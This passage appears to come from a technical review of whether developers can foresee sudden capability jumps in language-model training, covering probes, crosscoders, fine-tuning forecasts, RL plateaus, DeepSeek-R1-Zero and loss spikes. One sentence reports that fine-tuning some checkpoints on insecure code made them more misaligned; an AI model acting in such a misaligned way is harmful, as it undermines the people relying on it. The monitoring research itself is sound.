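He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. When it learned faster, the gap between probe and output closed sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. They expect the gap to matter mainly early in training, before the output layer has settled, so developers may get little warning from it of abilities that appear late.

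Other experiments show how a probe can mislead. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models at eight checkpoints on four families of task. From the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, the probe ranked a positive example above a negative one at least 99 per cent of the time in every model. The models' own answers improved much later, and by different amounts. On the same scale, where guessing scores 50 per cent, the model with 2.8 billion weights reached about 97 per cent, but the one with 1 billion levelled off near 71. An alarm based on the probe would have gone off at step 1,000 for both models.

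Xun also pushed the models' activity along the direction that the probe had learned. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this affected the answers no more than a random push of the same size. This suggests that although the models contained the information, they apparently weren't using it in the form the probe had found.

A probe can beat guessing on a network that has learned nothing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3's internal activity while the model read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence they had altered. On the untrained network, a probe found the right sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, over three times the rate of guessing (11.1 per cent). After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the same probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the 32-billion-weight model itself was still guessing.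 By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. A developer who uses probe scores as an early warning therefore needs to compare each one with the score at step 0.

Billa reports a similar gap in small transformers. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model learned to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit one, a probe scored 76 per cent and the model scored 44. But the probe was scored on each digit separately, while the model had to get the whole answer right. These answers have up to three digits, and 0.76³ is 0.44, so the difference in scoring alone could account for the gap.

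A low probe score isn't reassuring either. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because many features may share the same numbers and interfere with each other.

### Matching features across checkpoints

A probe looks for one thing that a researcher has chosen in advance. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can find features that nobody chose. But if they train one for each checkpoint, they get lists of features that are hard to match up. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single list for several checkpoints at once. Apart from a constant, it approximates the model's activity as

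activity at checkpoint t ≈ f₁ × d₁(t) + f₂ × d₂(t) + …

where f₁ is how strongly a piece of text activates feature 1, and d₁(t) is that feature's direction at checkpoint t. The activation is shared by all the checkpoints, but each has its own direction. A penalty during the crosscoder's training shrinks the direction almost to zero wherever the feature doesn't help, so its length shows when the feature formed.

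Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Some features existed in the untrained network and faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and the more complex ones tended to peak later.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Howe's alarm relies on this order, but these features formed far too late to warn a developer. Howe found that Pythia models could already continue repeated text by step 1,000, at least 9,000 steps before most of the induction features formed. The crosscoder covered only one middle layer, and the ability may have begun in another.

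Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb after phrases like "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance at any checkpoint. But the researchers ranked the features by their average contribution over the whole run, which a developer can't do halfway through.

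In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared three or four key checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion weights: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They estimated how much worse each checkpoint would do on grammar questions without a given feature, then calculated each checkpoint's share of that feature's total effect. In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 2 per cent of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68 per cent at 4 billion and 30 per cent at 286 billion.

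Over roughly the same period, from 128 million to 4 billion tokens, Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to over 90. The feature therefore became important as accuracy improved, and there are too few checkpoints to tell which happened first. Bayazit and colleagues had also chosen the checkpoints because accuracy and internal activity changed between them. Neither crosscoder study shows a feature becoming causally important before performance improves. Features also kept changing long after accuracy levelled off, as did the circuits that Yao and colleagues followed.

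### Bringing the jump forward

A developer can also fine-tune a checkpoint, which means training it further on a specific task, and then test whether it can do that task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at an earlier stage, than models that see only a few examples in their prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier this happened. This could help with the main weakness of loss thresholds, which is that a developer normally learns where a threshold is only when a model crosses it.

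The forecast has two parts. For a given number of fine-tuning examples, D, the score stays flat until the loss L falls below a threshold E, then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold itself depends on D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit A, B, k, α and C to the results of many fine-tuning runs. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

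Suppose the loss threshold is 2.20 nats with 6,400 fine-tuning examples, 2.10 with 800 and 2.00 with 100. Each eightfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.10, so it should be 1.90 with about 12 examples. A developer whose latest checkpoint has a loss of 1.95 could make this forecast before the ability appears.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion weights, and compared the forecasts with versions that had 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

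| Task | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from earlier checkpoints generally failed, some of them badly. On the mathematics problems, one attempt between two successful ones also missed narrowly.

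A forecast that is off by 0.1 nats can still be far off in time. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-weight version. They estimated that reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights, with an uncertainty range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta never trained such a model on the same data.

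The method should work within a single run, since all the OpenLLaMA checkpoints used for the fit came from one. When a model's size is fixed, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the ratios in the table imply that an ability arriving at step 100,000 could be forecast somewhere between steps 23,000 and 53,000. That would be far more notice than most internal signals provide. But Snell and colleagues tested their forecasts on larger models, not on later checkpoints of the same run. Applying the method within one run depends on their finding that models of different sizes performed alike at the same loss. If the loss is falling by 0.01 nats every 1,000 steps, an error of 0.1 nats would also shift the predicted arrival by 10,000 steps.

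The false-alarm rate is unknown, because larger models learned all four tasks. Nobody has tried the method on a task that a model can learn through fine-tuning but never through further pretraining. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already there or speeds up its formation.

### Abilities that switch off again

A model may not keep an ability once it has gained it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) and found that models can switch abruptly back and forth between a shallow solution and a general one.

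In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 62. A model that continues the pattern answers 33, while one that does the subtraction answers 6. The larger OLMo 3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

A score of 81 per cent on 494 questions would vary by only about 2 points by chance, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the switching. The switching also appeared when Wen and colleagues measured the difference in probability between the two answers, which gives partial credit. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics word problems, stayed stable. The model could probably still subtract, but for a while it followed the tempting pattern instead.

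In another test, Wen and colleagues gave the model 90 unremarkable facts about Hitler and asked it questions as if it were him. From 2 trillion tokens onward, it gave the right name about 90 per cent of the time. On questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, accuracy swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next. This result is less reliable because the test has only five questions.

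The smaller OLMo 3 model more often stayed with the shallow solution throughout. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two solutions compete for the model's limited capacity and that which one prevails depends on recent training data. In a preliminary experiment, they selected data that had favoured one of the solutions, and further training on that data kept the model using it.

The switching also affects fine-tuning. Training on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Snell's method is less sensitive to this variation because it fits a curve through many checkpoints. But a developer who fine-tuned only the latest checkpoint could get an unrepresentative result.

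A failed test at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, and a pass doesn't show that the ability will last. If a model used the general solution at half of its checkpoints, a single test would miss it half the time. Five tests would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time, provided the checkpoints were far enough apart for the results to be independent. An apparent jump might also be the return of an ability that the model had shown before.

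Some abilities seem to be permanent. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a Pythia model had learned to continue a repeated number sequence, it didn't go back to a wrong answer. This let them find the first successful checkpoint by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. That shortcut could identify the wrong checkpoint for an ability that comes and goes. Number repetition may be more stable because there is no plausible wrong answer that the model might give instead.

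Internal measurements were little help in identifying the checkpoints that used general solutions. In the May 2026 version of the study, Wen and colleagues tried several measures of how complex a model's activity and gradients were. Even with the best layer chosen for each measure, the average correlations were only 0.45 to 0.54, and a random measure chosen in the same way reached 0.40.

### Cost, spacing and the choice of ability

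The methods differ in how much work they take and in what a developer must know beforehand.

| Method | Must the developer name the ability? | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, and label a few hundred examples | Run each checkpoint on the examples and fit a classifier |
| Crosscoder | Not to find features, but to link them to an ability | About 12 hours on one graphics processor for three checkpoints of a billion-weight model |
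| Fine-tuning | Yes, and provide hundreds or thousands of training examples | Many short training runs |
| Behavioural tests | Yes, including the tempting wrong answer | Run each checkpoint on the questions |

Fine-tuning is the most demanding of these methods to repeat often. Testing one ability at eight checkpoints with six amounts of data would take 48 training runs. But fine-tuning can use widely spaced checkpoints, because it relies on a trend.

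Behavioural tests take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, and doing so may be necessary. The *ZGCM-1* developers tested 54 checkpoints over 4.19 trillion tokens, an average of one every 78 billion. OLMo 3's accuracy collapsed and recovered within 40 billion tokens, so tests that far apart could have missed the whole episode. More frequent tests also need enough questions. Some of the *ZGCM-1* tests had 50, so a single answer changed the score by 2 points.

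Only crosscoders could draw attention to an ability that nobody had thought to test for. A developer could look through the newest features for worrying subjects, but there could be many to check. The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained had 98,304 features, for a model with only 160 million weights. Using another language model to summarise what the features respond to, as they did for a sample, would make the search feasible. But a feature that responds to text about computer viruses might mean only that the model recognises the subject, not that it can write a virus.

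## Do abilities jump during reinforcement learning?

During pretraining, a model learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning (RL) it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score for all of them. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model can't learn from the scores how to do better, so its success rate can stay near zero for hundreds of steps and then climb quickly. Whether a developer can predict the climb depends largely on whether the model was already succeeding occasionally, but too rarely for an ordinary test to show it.

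### Why RL stalls and then takes off

RL is easiest on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such problems to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This model went straight from pretraining to RL, with no worked examples of reasoning in between. It makes 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. The training procedure then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

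advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and the others have an advantage of about −0.26 each. If eight are correct, the correct attempts each have an advantage of 1 and the incorrect ones −1. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem, as with ZGCM-1.

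DeepSeek used 32 problems per step. If the model had the same success rate on all of them, this is how many would give it a success to learn from:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Problems out of 32 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |

Each success makes further successes more likely, which gives the model more to learn from. Suppose that every success raises a small success rate p by the same proportion. Successes arrive at a rate proportional to p, so p grows at a rate proportional to its square:

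dp/dt = cp², which gives 1/p = 1/p₀ − ct

Here p₀ is the starting rate and c is a constant. Raising p from 0.1 to 1 per cent lowers 1/p from 1,000 to 100, and raising it from 1 to 10 per cent lowers 1/p from 100 to 10. If the first rise takes 900 steps, the second takes 90. Barak and colleagues' simplified network for the parity puzzle followed the same kind of equation, which produces a long plateau and then a jump. Real training is messier, because learning one problem can undo progress on another.

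The process can't start if the success rate is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a task in which a model must find a path through a graph. When the starting model never produced a correct answer, it didn't help to reward partial progress, encourage more varied attempts or assign credit to individual steps more accurately. After they added easier problems to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard ones with the same RL algorithm.

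A plateau alone is not a sign that a jump is coming. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its score rose, then levelled off around step 2,000, below the score of a smaller published model.

### Hundreds of steps near zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a plateau followed by a jump. The researchers started with Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned it into a small programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none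 of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

The model made no progress under ordinary RL, which rewarded only fully correct programs. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding it for the share of test cases that its program passed. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, and the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. At their pace of 1,000 steps in about three days, this plateau lasted about 32 hours. The success rate then rose sharply, and by the end of training the model solved the whole family.

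A developer might have seen progress during those hours by counting the fully correct programs. Each step included 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about four correct programs per step. If the count rose from one every few steps to several per step, a logarithmic graph would show the rise while an ordinary graph still looked flat. Sun and colleagues say only that the rate during the plateau was below 1 per cent, so it isn't clear how much warning a developer would have had.

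Partial credit was a less reliable sign. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of test cases passed also rose modestly and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. A developer who expected a jump because of the early rise would have been wrong.

The choice of training problems also affected whether the jump happened. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the partial-credit stage with training on easier puzzles and then on one of two intermediate puzzle families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master the target puzzles after training on the family about matching patterns of colours, but not after training on the one that treated the colours as binary numbers. Reusing the model's earlier successes during training made the jump happen earlier, though the model then took longer to reach its final score.

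In RL the developer chooses the training problems, so it's easier to know which ability to watch for, but harder to know how far that ability will extend beyond those problems. Sun and colleagues also trained the Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70 per cent at around step 200. Afterwards the model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined features it had practised only separately, such as gravity and a moving container. It still failed almost completely on special cases where the motion repeats perfectly.

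An average over many problems can hide jumps on individual ones, just as the average loss can. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* demonstrates this in a toy network of 800 points, where RL has to find routes between 128 pairs of them. Success rose sharply on each route that the network learned late in training, and the variance of solution length peaked at the same time. Both results come from the toy network, not from a language model.

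### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), another version of Guo and colleagues' paper, breaks down the model's progress on a different set of problems by difficulty. Accuracy quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent on the three easiest of five levels. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent over the run.

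The model also made one sharp jump, at step 8,200, when both its accuracy and the length of its answers rose. DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the researchers attribute the jump to that change. Some of the jump may not have been new learning, since the old limit would have cut off long attempts before they reached an answer. A developer could check for this by testing the latest checkpoint with the longer limit before using that limit in training.

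The best-known claim about this run is that the model suddenly learned to question its own work. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a checkpoint's output breaks off in the middle of some algebra with "Wait, wait", mentions an "aha moment" and goes back over the steps. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The combined count of ten reflection-related words, including "mistake" and "check", rose more gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level. The answers also got longer, so these counts may exaggerate how much more often the model checked its work.

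Later work found that much of this behaviour existed before RL. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the pretrained model that DeepSeek had started from and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some answers. After RL it did so more often, but answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models that were still in pretraining flawed reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could sometimes recognise and correct the mistake. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model's internal activity differs clearly between contexts that lead to reflection and contexts that don't, even if the model rarely reflects in its answers.

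*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the word "wait" as a signal. It examined 18 RL runs that began with pretrained models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model improved from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent while using the word only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format, so not all of that gain was in mathematical skill.

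In the open model OLMo 3, "wait" became common before RL, during a training stage whose data included written-out reasoning. RL then raised its frequency from about 5 to a peak of 17 uses per 1,000 tokens. An alarm based on the word would have missed large gains in most of the 18 runs. In OLMo 3, it would have detected a habit that came from earlier training data.

### Does RL create abilities or make them reliable?

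Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Sun and colleagues summarise the sceptical case, which rests largely on 2025 work by Yue and colleagues. That work compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The model did better after RL when given one attempt, but the original model did as well or better when both were given many. This suggests that RL mostly makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Wu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this kind of RL can't take a model beyond what it could already produce.

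Both results can hold at once. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of 90 problems in 5 per cent of its attempts and never solves another 10. With one attempt per problem, it solves 4.5 per cent of the 100 on average, and with 100 attempts it solves about 89 per cent. After RL, it always solves 70 of those 90 problems but can no longer solve the other 20. It now scores 70 per cent with any number of attempts, which is far better than before for someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can ask 100 times and check the answers.

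A model can lose solutions this way during RL because training on one problem affects others. In the toy network of *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, two routes may pass through the same point but need different exits. RL strengthens the exit that already leads to more successes, and the other route disappears. The researchers also saw a language model with 1.5 billion weights learn to solve individual problems and then forget how, but they could trace the cause only in the toy network.

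Sun and colleagues, however, cite an experiment called ProRL, in which longer RL training expanded what a model could do on puzzles it was initially bad at. Their own Manufactoria result is stronger evidence that RL can teach new abilities, because the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each before training and solved the whole family afterward. They conclude that RL can either teach new abilities or only strengthen existing ones, depending on the reward, the training data and the difficulty of the problems.

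Even this result doesn't prove that the starting model had no chance of success. The model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of the 100 test puzzles, but a model with a true average success rate of 0.02 per cent would still do that about 8 per cent of the time. Whether such rare successes count as an existing ability depends partly on the definition. They could warn a developer only if a practical number of attempts would reveal them.

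### Looking for rare successes

If RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a developer can look for them before the run starts. With success rate p on a problem and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one success is:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 128 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
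| 3,000 | 95% |

A thousand failures do not rule out that the model can solve the problem, since a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand independent attempts would fail all thousand about 37 per cent of the time. Spreading the attempts over many similar problems gives a better estimate for the whole group and makes the result depend less on any one problem.

This kind of test can take much less compute than a large RL run. A thousand attempts at each of 100 problems is 100,000 attempts, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in 195 training steps. The full run of 10,400 steps took about 198 hours on 512 processors. At the same pace, the test would take under four hours, or about 2 per cent of the run.

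Lucky guesses can cause false alarms, however. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, and a thousand such guesses would include the correct answer 63 per cent of the time. The developer would have to check the reasoning behind a rare success or use problems that are much harder to guess, such as writing programs that must pass many tests.

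Testing only before the run would also miss some jumps. The Manufactoria model failed with 128 attempts before training, but partial credit then moved it closer to a solution. If its success rate during the plateau was 0.5 per cent on every puzzle, 128 attempts would have had a 47 per cent chance of solving any given puzzle. A developer should therefore repeat the test on checkpoints from the plateau. Better prompts or tools can also raise the success rate without training, so the test should use the best ones available.

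Repeated tests might also help to predict when a jump will come. If the success rate p is 0.1 per cent at step 1,000 and 0.2 per cent at step 1,500, then 1/p has fallen from 1,000 to 500. If 1/p keeps falling at the same speed, the jump should come at around step 2,000. With 10,000 attempts at each checkpoint, the developer would expect 10 successes and then 20, but chance would typically change these counts by 3 or 4. The forecast would therefore be rough, and it relies on a simplified equation. None of these studies measured how early pass@k begins to rise before a jump, or how often it rises without one.

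### Other possible signals

Some developers may already track the variance of the reward. When the reward is either 0 or 1, its variance for a given problem is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the variance adds no information. Like the variance in solution length, it peaks too late to serve as a warning.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, is hard to use as a warning of a new ability. In the toy network, RL lowers entropy as one exit from each point becomes much more likely than the others. This happens both when the network learns a route and when it loses one.

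Answer length is also an ambiguous signal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, but in the 1.5-billion-weight model, correct answers became shorter while it was learning quickly and longer once progress slowed. The researchers used that turning point to decide when to briefly train the model on its own correct solutions to problems that were hard for it. Doing this at the turning point improved the final model, especially when it could make many attempts. Doing it at step 400 caused a sharp drop in reward, and further RL only brought the model back to its earlier level. The turning point may help a developer decide when to adjust a run, but it doesn't show which ability will come next.

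*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tested whether the LLC tracks jumps in RL. The agent, a simulated mouse, had to reach cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In many episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, taking the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. It kept each of the first two strategies for a long time, then switched rapidly to the next.

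Across 25 runs, the average LLC was about 28 with the first strategy, 126 with the second and 329 with the third. It rose during the switches between strategies, as the mouse's performance improved, so a developer could have used it to detect a change under way but not to predict one. The LLC also fell slowly during the last stage, when the mouse's behaviour was hardly changing.

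## How can a warning be told from training noise?

Many of the signals proposed as warnings respond to sudden problems in training as well as to new abilities. The most common such problem is a loss spike. On the loss curve, a spike is hard to mistake for a new ability because the loss rises instead of falling. But it also shifts the weights and makes the losses on many examples rise together, and Hennick and Corlouer's method would treat that shared rise as a sign of a coming change. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a language model with 300 billion weights, a long spike can also push benchmark scores almost down to the level of guessing. When the scores recover, the graph looks like a capability jump.

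### How a spike starts

Most large models train with Adam or a close relative, a procedure that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. For every weight it keeps a running average of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and another of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight by

learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

A spike can start like this:

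1. For a long time, a weight's gradient is about 0.01. The averages are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by one learning rate per step.
2. An unusual batch produces a gradient of 1. With common settings, the newest value counts for 10 per cent of the first average but only 0.1 per cent of the second. The averages become 0.109 and 0.0011, and the weight moves 3.3 times as far as usual.
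3. If the next two gradients are also 1, the weight moves 4.3 and then 5 times as far as usual, because the second average is slow to catch up.
4. If many weights do this at once, the model overshoots and the loss jumps.
5. The second average catches up, the steps shrink and the loss usually recovers.

If the newest squared gradient counts for 5 per cent instead, the weight in step 2 moves only half as far as usual. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which shortening Adam's memory in this way removed the spikes. In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), 14 of 15 loss spikes in a large image model came one to eight steps after a jump in an optimiser statistic.

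A spike can also happen without an unusual batch if the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, this happens when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, because each step across a valley in the loss then lands higher on the opposite wall. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model of two weights, whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero all along the floor of a curved valley, but the curvature is higher in some parts than in others. With a learning rate of 0.95, training is stable only where the curvature is below 2.11. When training starts where the curvature is higher, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights bounce along the valley until they settle where the curvature is 2.01. Which mechanism causes the spikes in large runs is still an open question.

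### Failures that build up slowly

Some failures take thousands of steps to develop, and these have clearer precursors than most abilities do. One such failure begins in the attention heads. A head's attention scores are products of queries and keys, so if both double in size, the scores quadruple. Very large scores make the head attend to only one position. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this in small models by raising the learning rate, and every run whose largest score passed about 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores at step 2,000 across several model sizes and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion weights would fail at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained a model of that size at that learning rate, and it failed as predicted.

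That forecast from small models to a larger one succeeded, though it predicted a slow divergence and not a spike. Developers can prevent the divergence by normalising the queries and keys, which added 34 per cent to the training time in *YuLan-Mini* (2024).

Rounding errors can also build up. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with 404 million weights that had nearly the same loss for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered. Adam had been pushing the scores for all possible next tokens in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But bfloat16, a common low-precision format, can distinguish 4 from 4.5 but not 1,004 from 1,004.5. The rounding error grew by orders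 of magnitude before each failure, and calculating the scores more precisely prevented the failures.

### Jumps that the developer causes

A developer can cause a jump in the loss by changing the training settings. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, reports spikes when the batch size increases. The learning rate rises with the batch size while Adam's average still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are briefly too large.

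Changing the data has a more lasting effect. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models on six open models, describes a change to the data mixture partway through training the largest, which has 375 billion weights. The developers also reset the optimiser and warmed up the learning rate again. The loss averaged 0.88 before the change and 1.10 just after it. By the end of pretraining, 8 trillion tokens later, it was still 0.98, although the model had presumably improved. Their automatic monitor looked for runs of steps with a loss above 0.97, among other conditions. That threshold suited the old mixture, but the ordinary loss on the new one was above it.

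The loss can also fall at a boundary. In the next part of training, one stage ended at a loss of 0.65, and the following stage, with texts up to four times as long, began at 0.51. This drop of 0.14 nats is about as large as the one between GPT-4 and the OpenAI model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but it came mostly from the change in training text. Measuring the loss on the same held-out text throughout training avoids this problem. Changes near a boundary still deserve attention, because new data can bring real abilities, as it did in the final stage of OLMo-2-1B.

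### From PaLM to K2-Horizon

*COPUS* reports that Google's researchers saw roughly 20 spikes in 2022 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

*K2-Horizon* suggests that spikes are still common four years later. Its developers counted them with a measure that adapts to the recent loss:

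z = (loss − recent median) ÷ typical deviation from that median

A spike begins when the loss is more than 5 typical deviations above its median. In one example, the loss was 1.07 and the median was 0.89, a gap of about 15 typical deviations, so one typical deviation was about 0.012 nats. That is about six times the 0.002-nat drop that a new ability affecting one token in a thousand might cause.

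| Model size (weights) | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 154 | 222 | 40 |

The counts aren't comparable with PaLM's because this rule also catches small spikes that the PaLM team may not have counted. Many of the spikes were very short. In the first phase of the largest run, half of the spikes remaining in the final version lasted four steps or fewer, so a monitor that waits for a change to persist would ignore most of them.

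Monitoring also has to continue late into the run. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model from the same developers, reports that nearly all of that model's spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the five newer models that kept the learning rate at its peak, only 43 to 67 per cent of spikes came that early, and the developers suspect that the constant learning rate is the reason. The overall size of the gradient gave almost no warning of a spike. It was informative only in the last ten steps beforehand, when it may already have been part of the spike.

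One episode helps distinguish bad data from a bad model state as the cause of a loss spike. Near step 199,555 of the largest run, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The developers resumed repeatedly from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked almost immediately. When they resumed from step 196,000 instead, training passed the same point without a spike, though other spikes soon followed. If the batches were the same, they can't have been the only cause. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues similarly found that skipping the triggering batches only delayed the next spike.

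The episode also shows why replaying a run can be a poor check on an alarm. If the signal comes back after a restart from the nearest checkpoint, the cause may be a fault already in that checkpoint. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint, with the data in a different order, is a better test.

### Two bad runs out of fifty

Some runs go wrong for longer than a spike lasts. *PolyPythias* covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Its two outlier runs were both at the largest size, and their scores dropped suddenly.

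The researchers looked for early signs in summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread. They used a statistical model to sort every checkpoint into one of five states, numbered 0 to 4. Healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs entered state 2 too early, never reached state 3, jumped to state 4 and then fell back to earlier states. When they jumped to state 4, their weight matrices began to stretch inputs much more in some directions than in others. This unevenness later dropped abruptly, and the scores fell at the same time.

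The states of the bad runs differed from those of the healthy runs long before the scores did, but a developer would have had trouble acting on this. The researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps (84 per cent of the run) to predict final scores reliably. They also compared each run's statistics with those of other seeds at the same checkpoint, and a frontier developer has no other seeds. For the models with 160 million weights, where no run failed, the same method explained only 3 per cent of the variation in scores, so it can recognise a broken run but seems much less able to rank healthy ones.

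### How much scores vary between checkpoints

Benchmark scores fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues measured this on 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* (2025). Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with about a billion weights, accuracy on a set of hard science questions varied by up to 1.7 percentage points.

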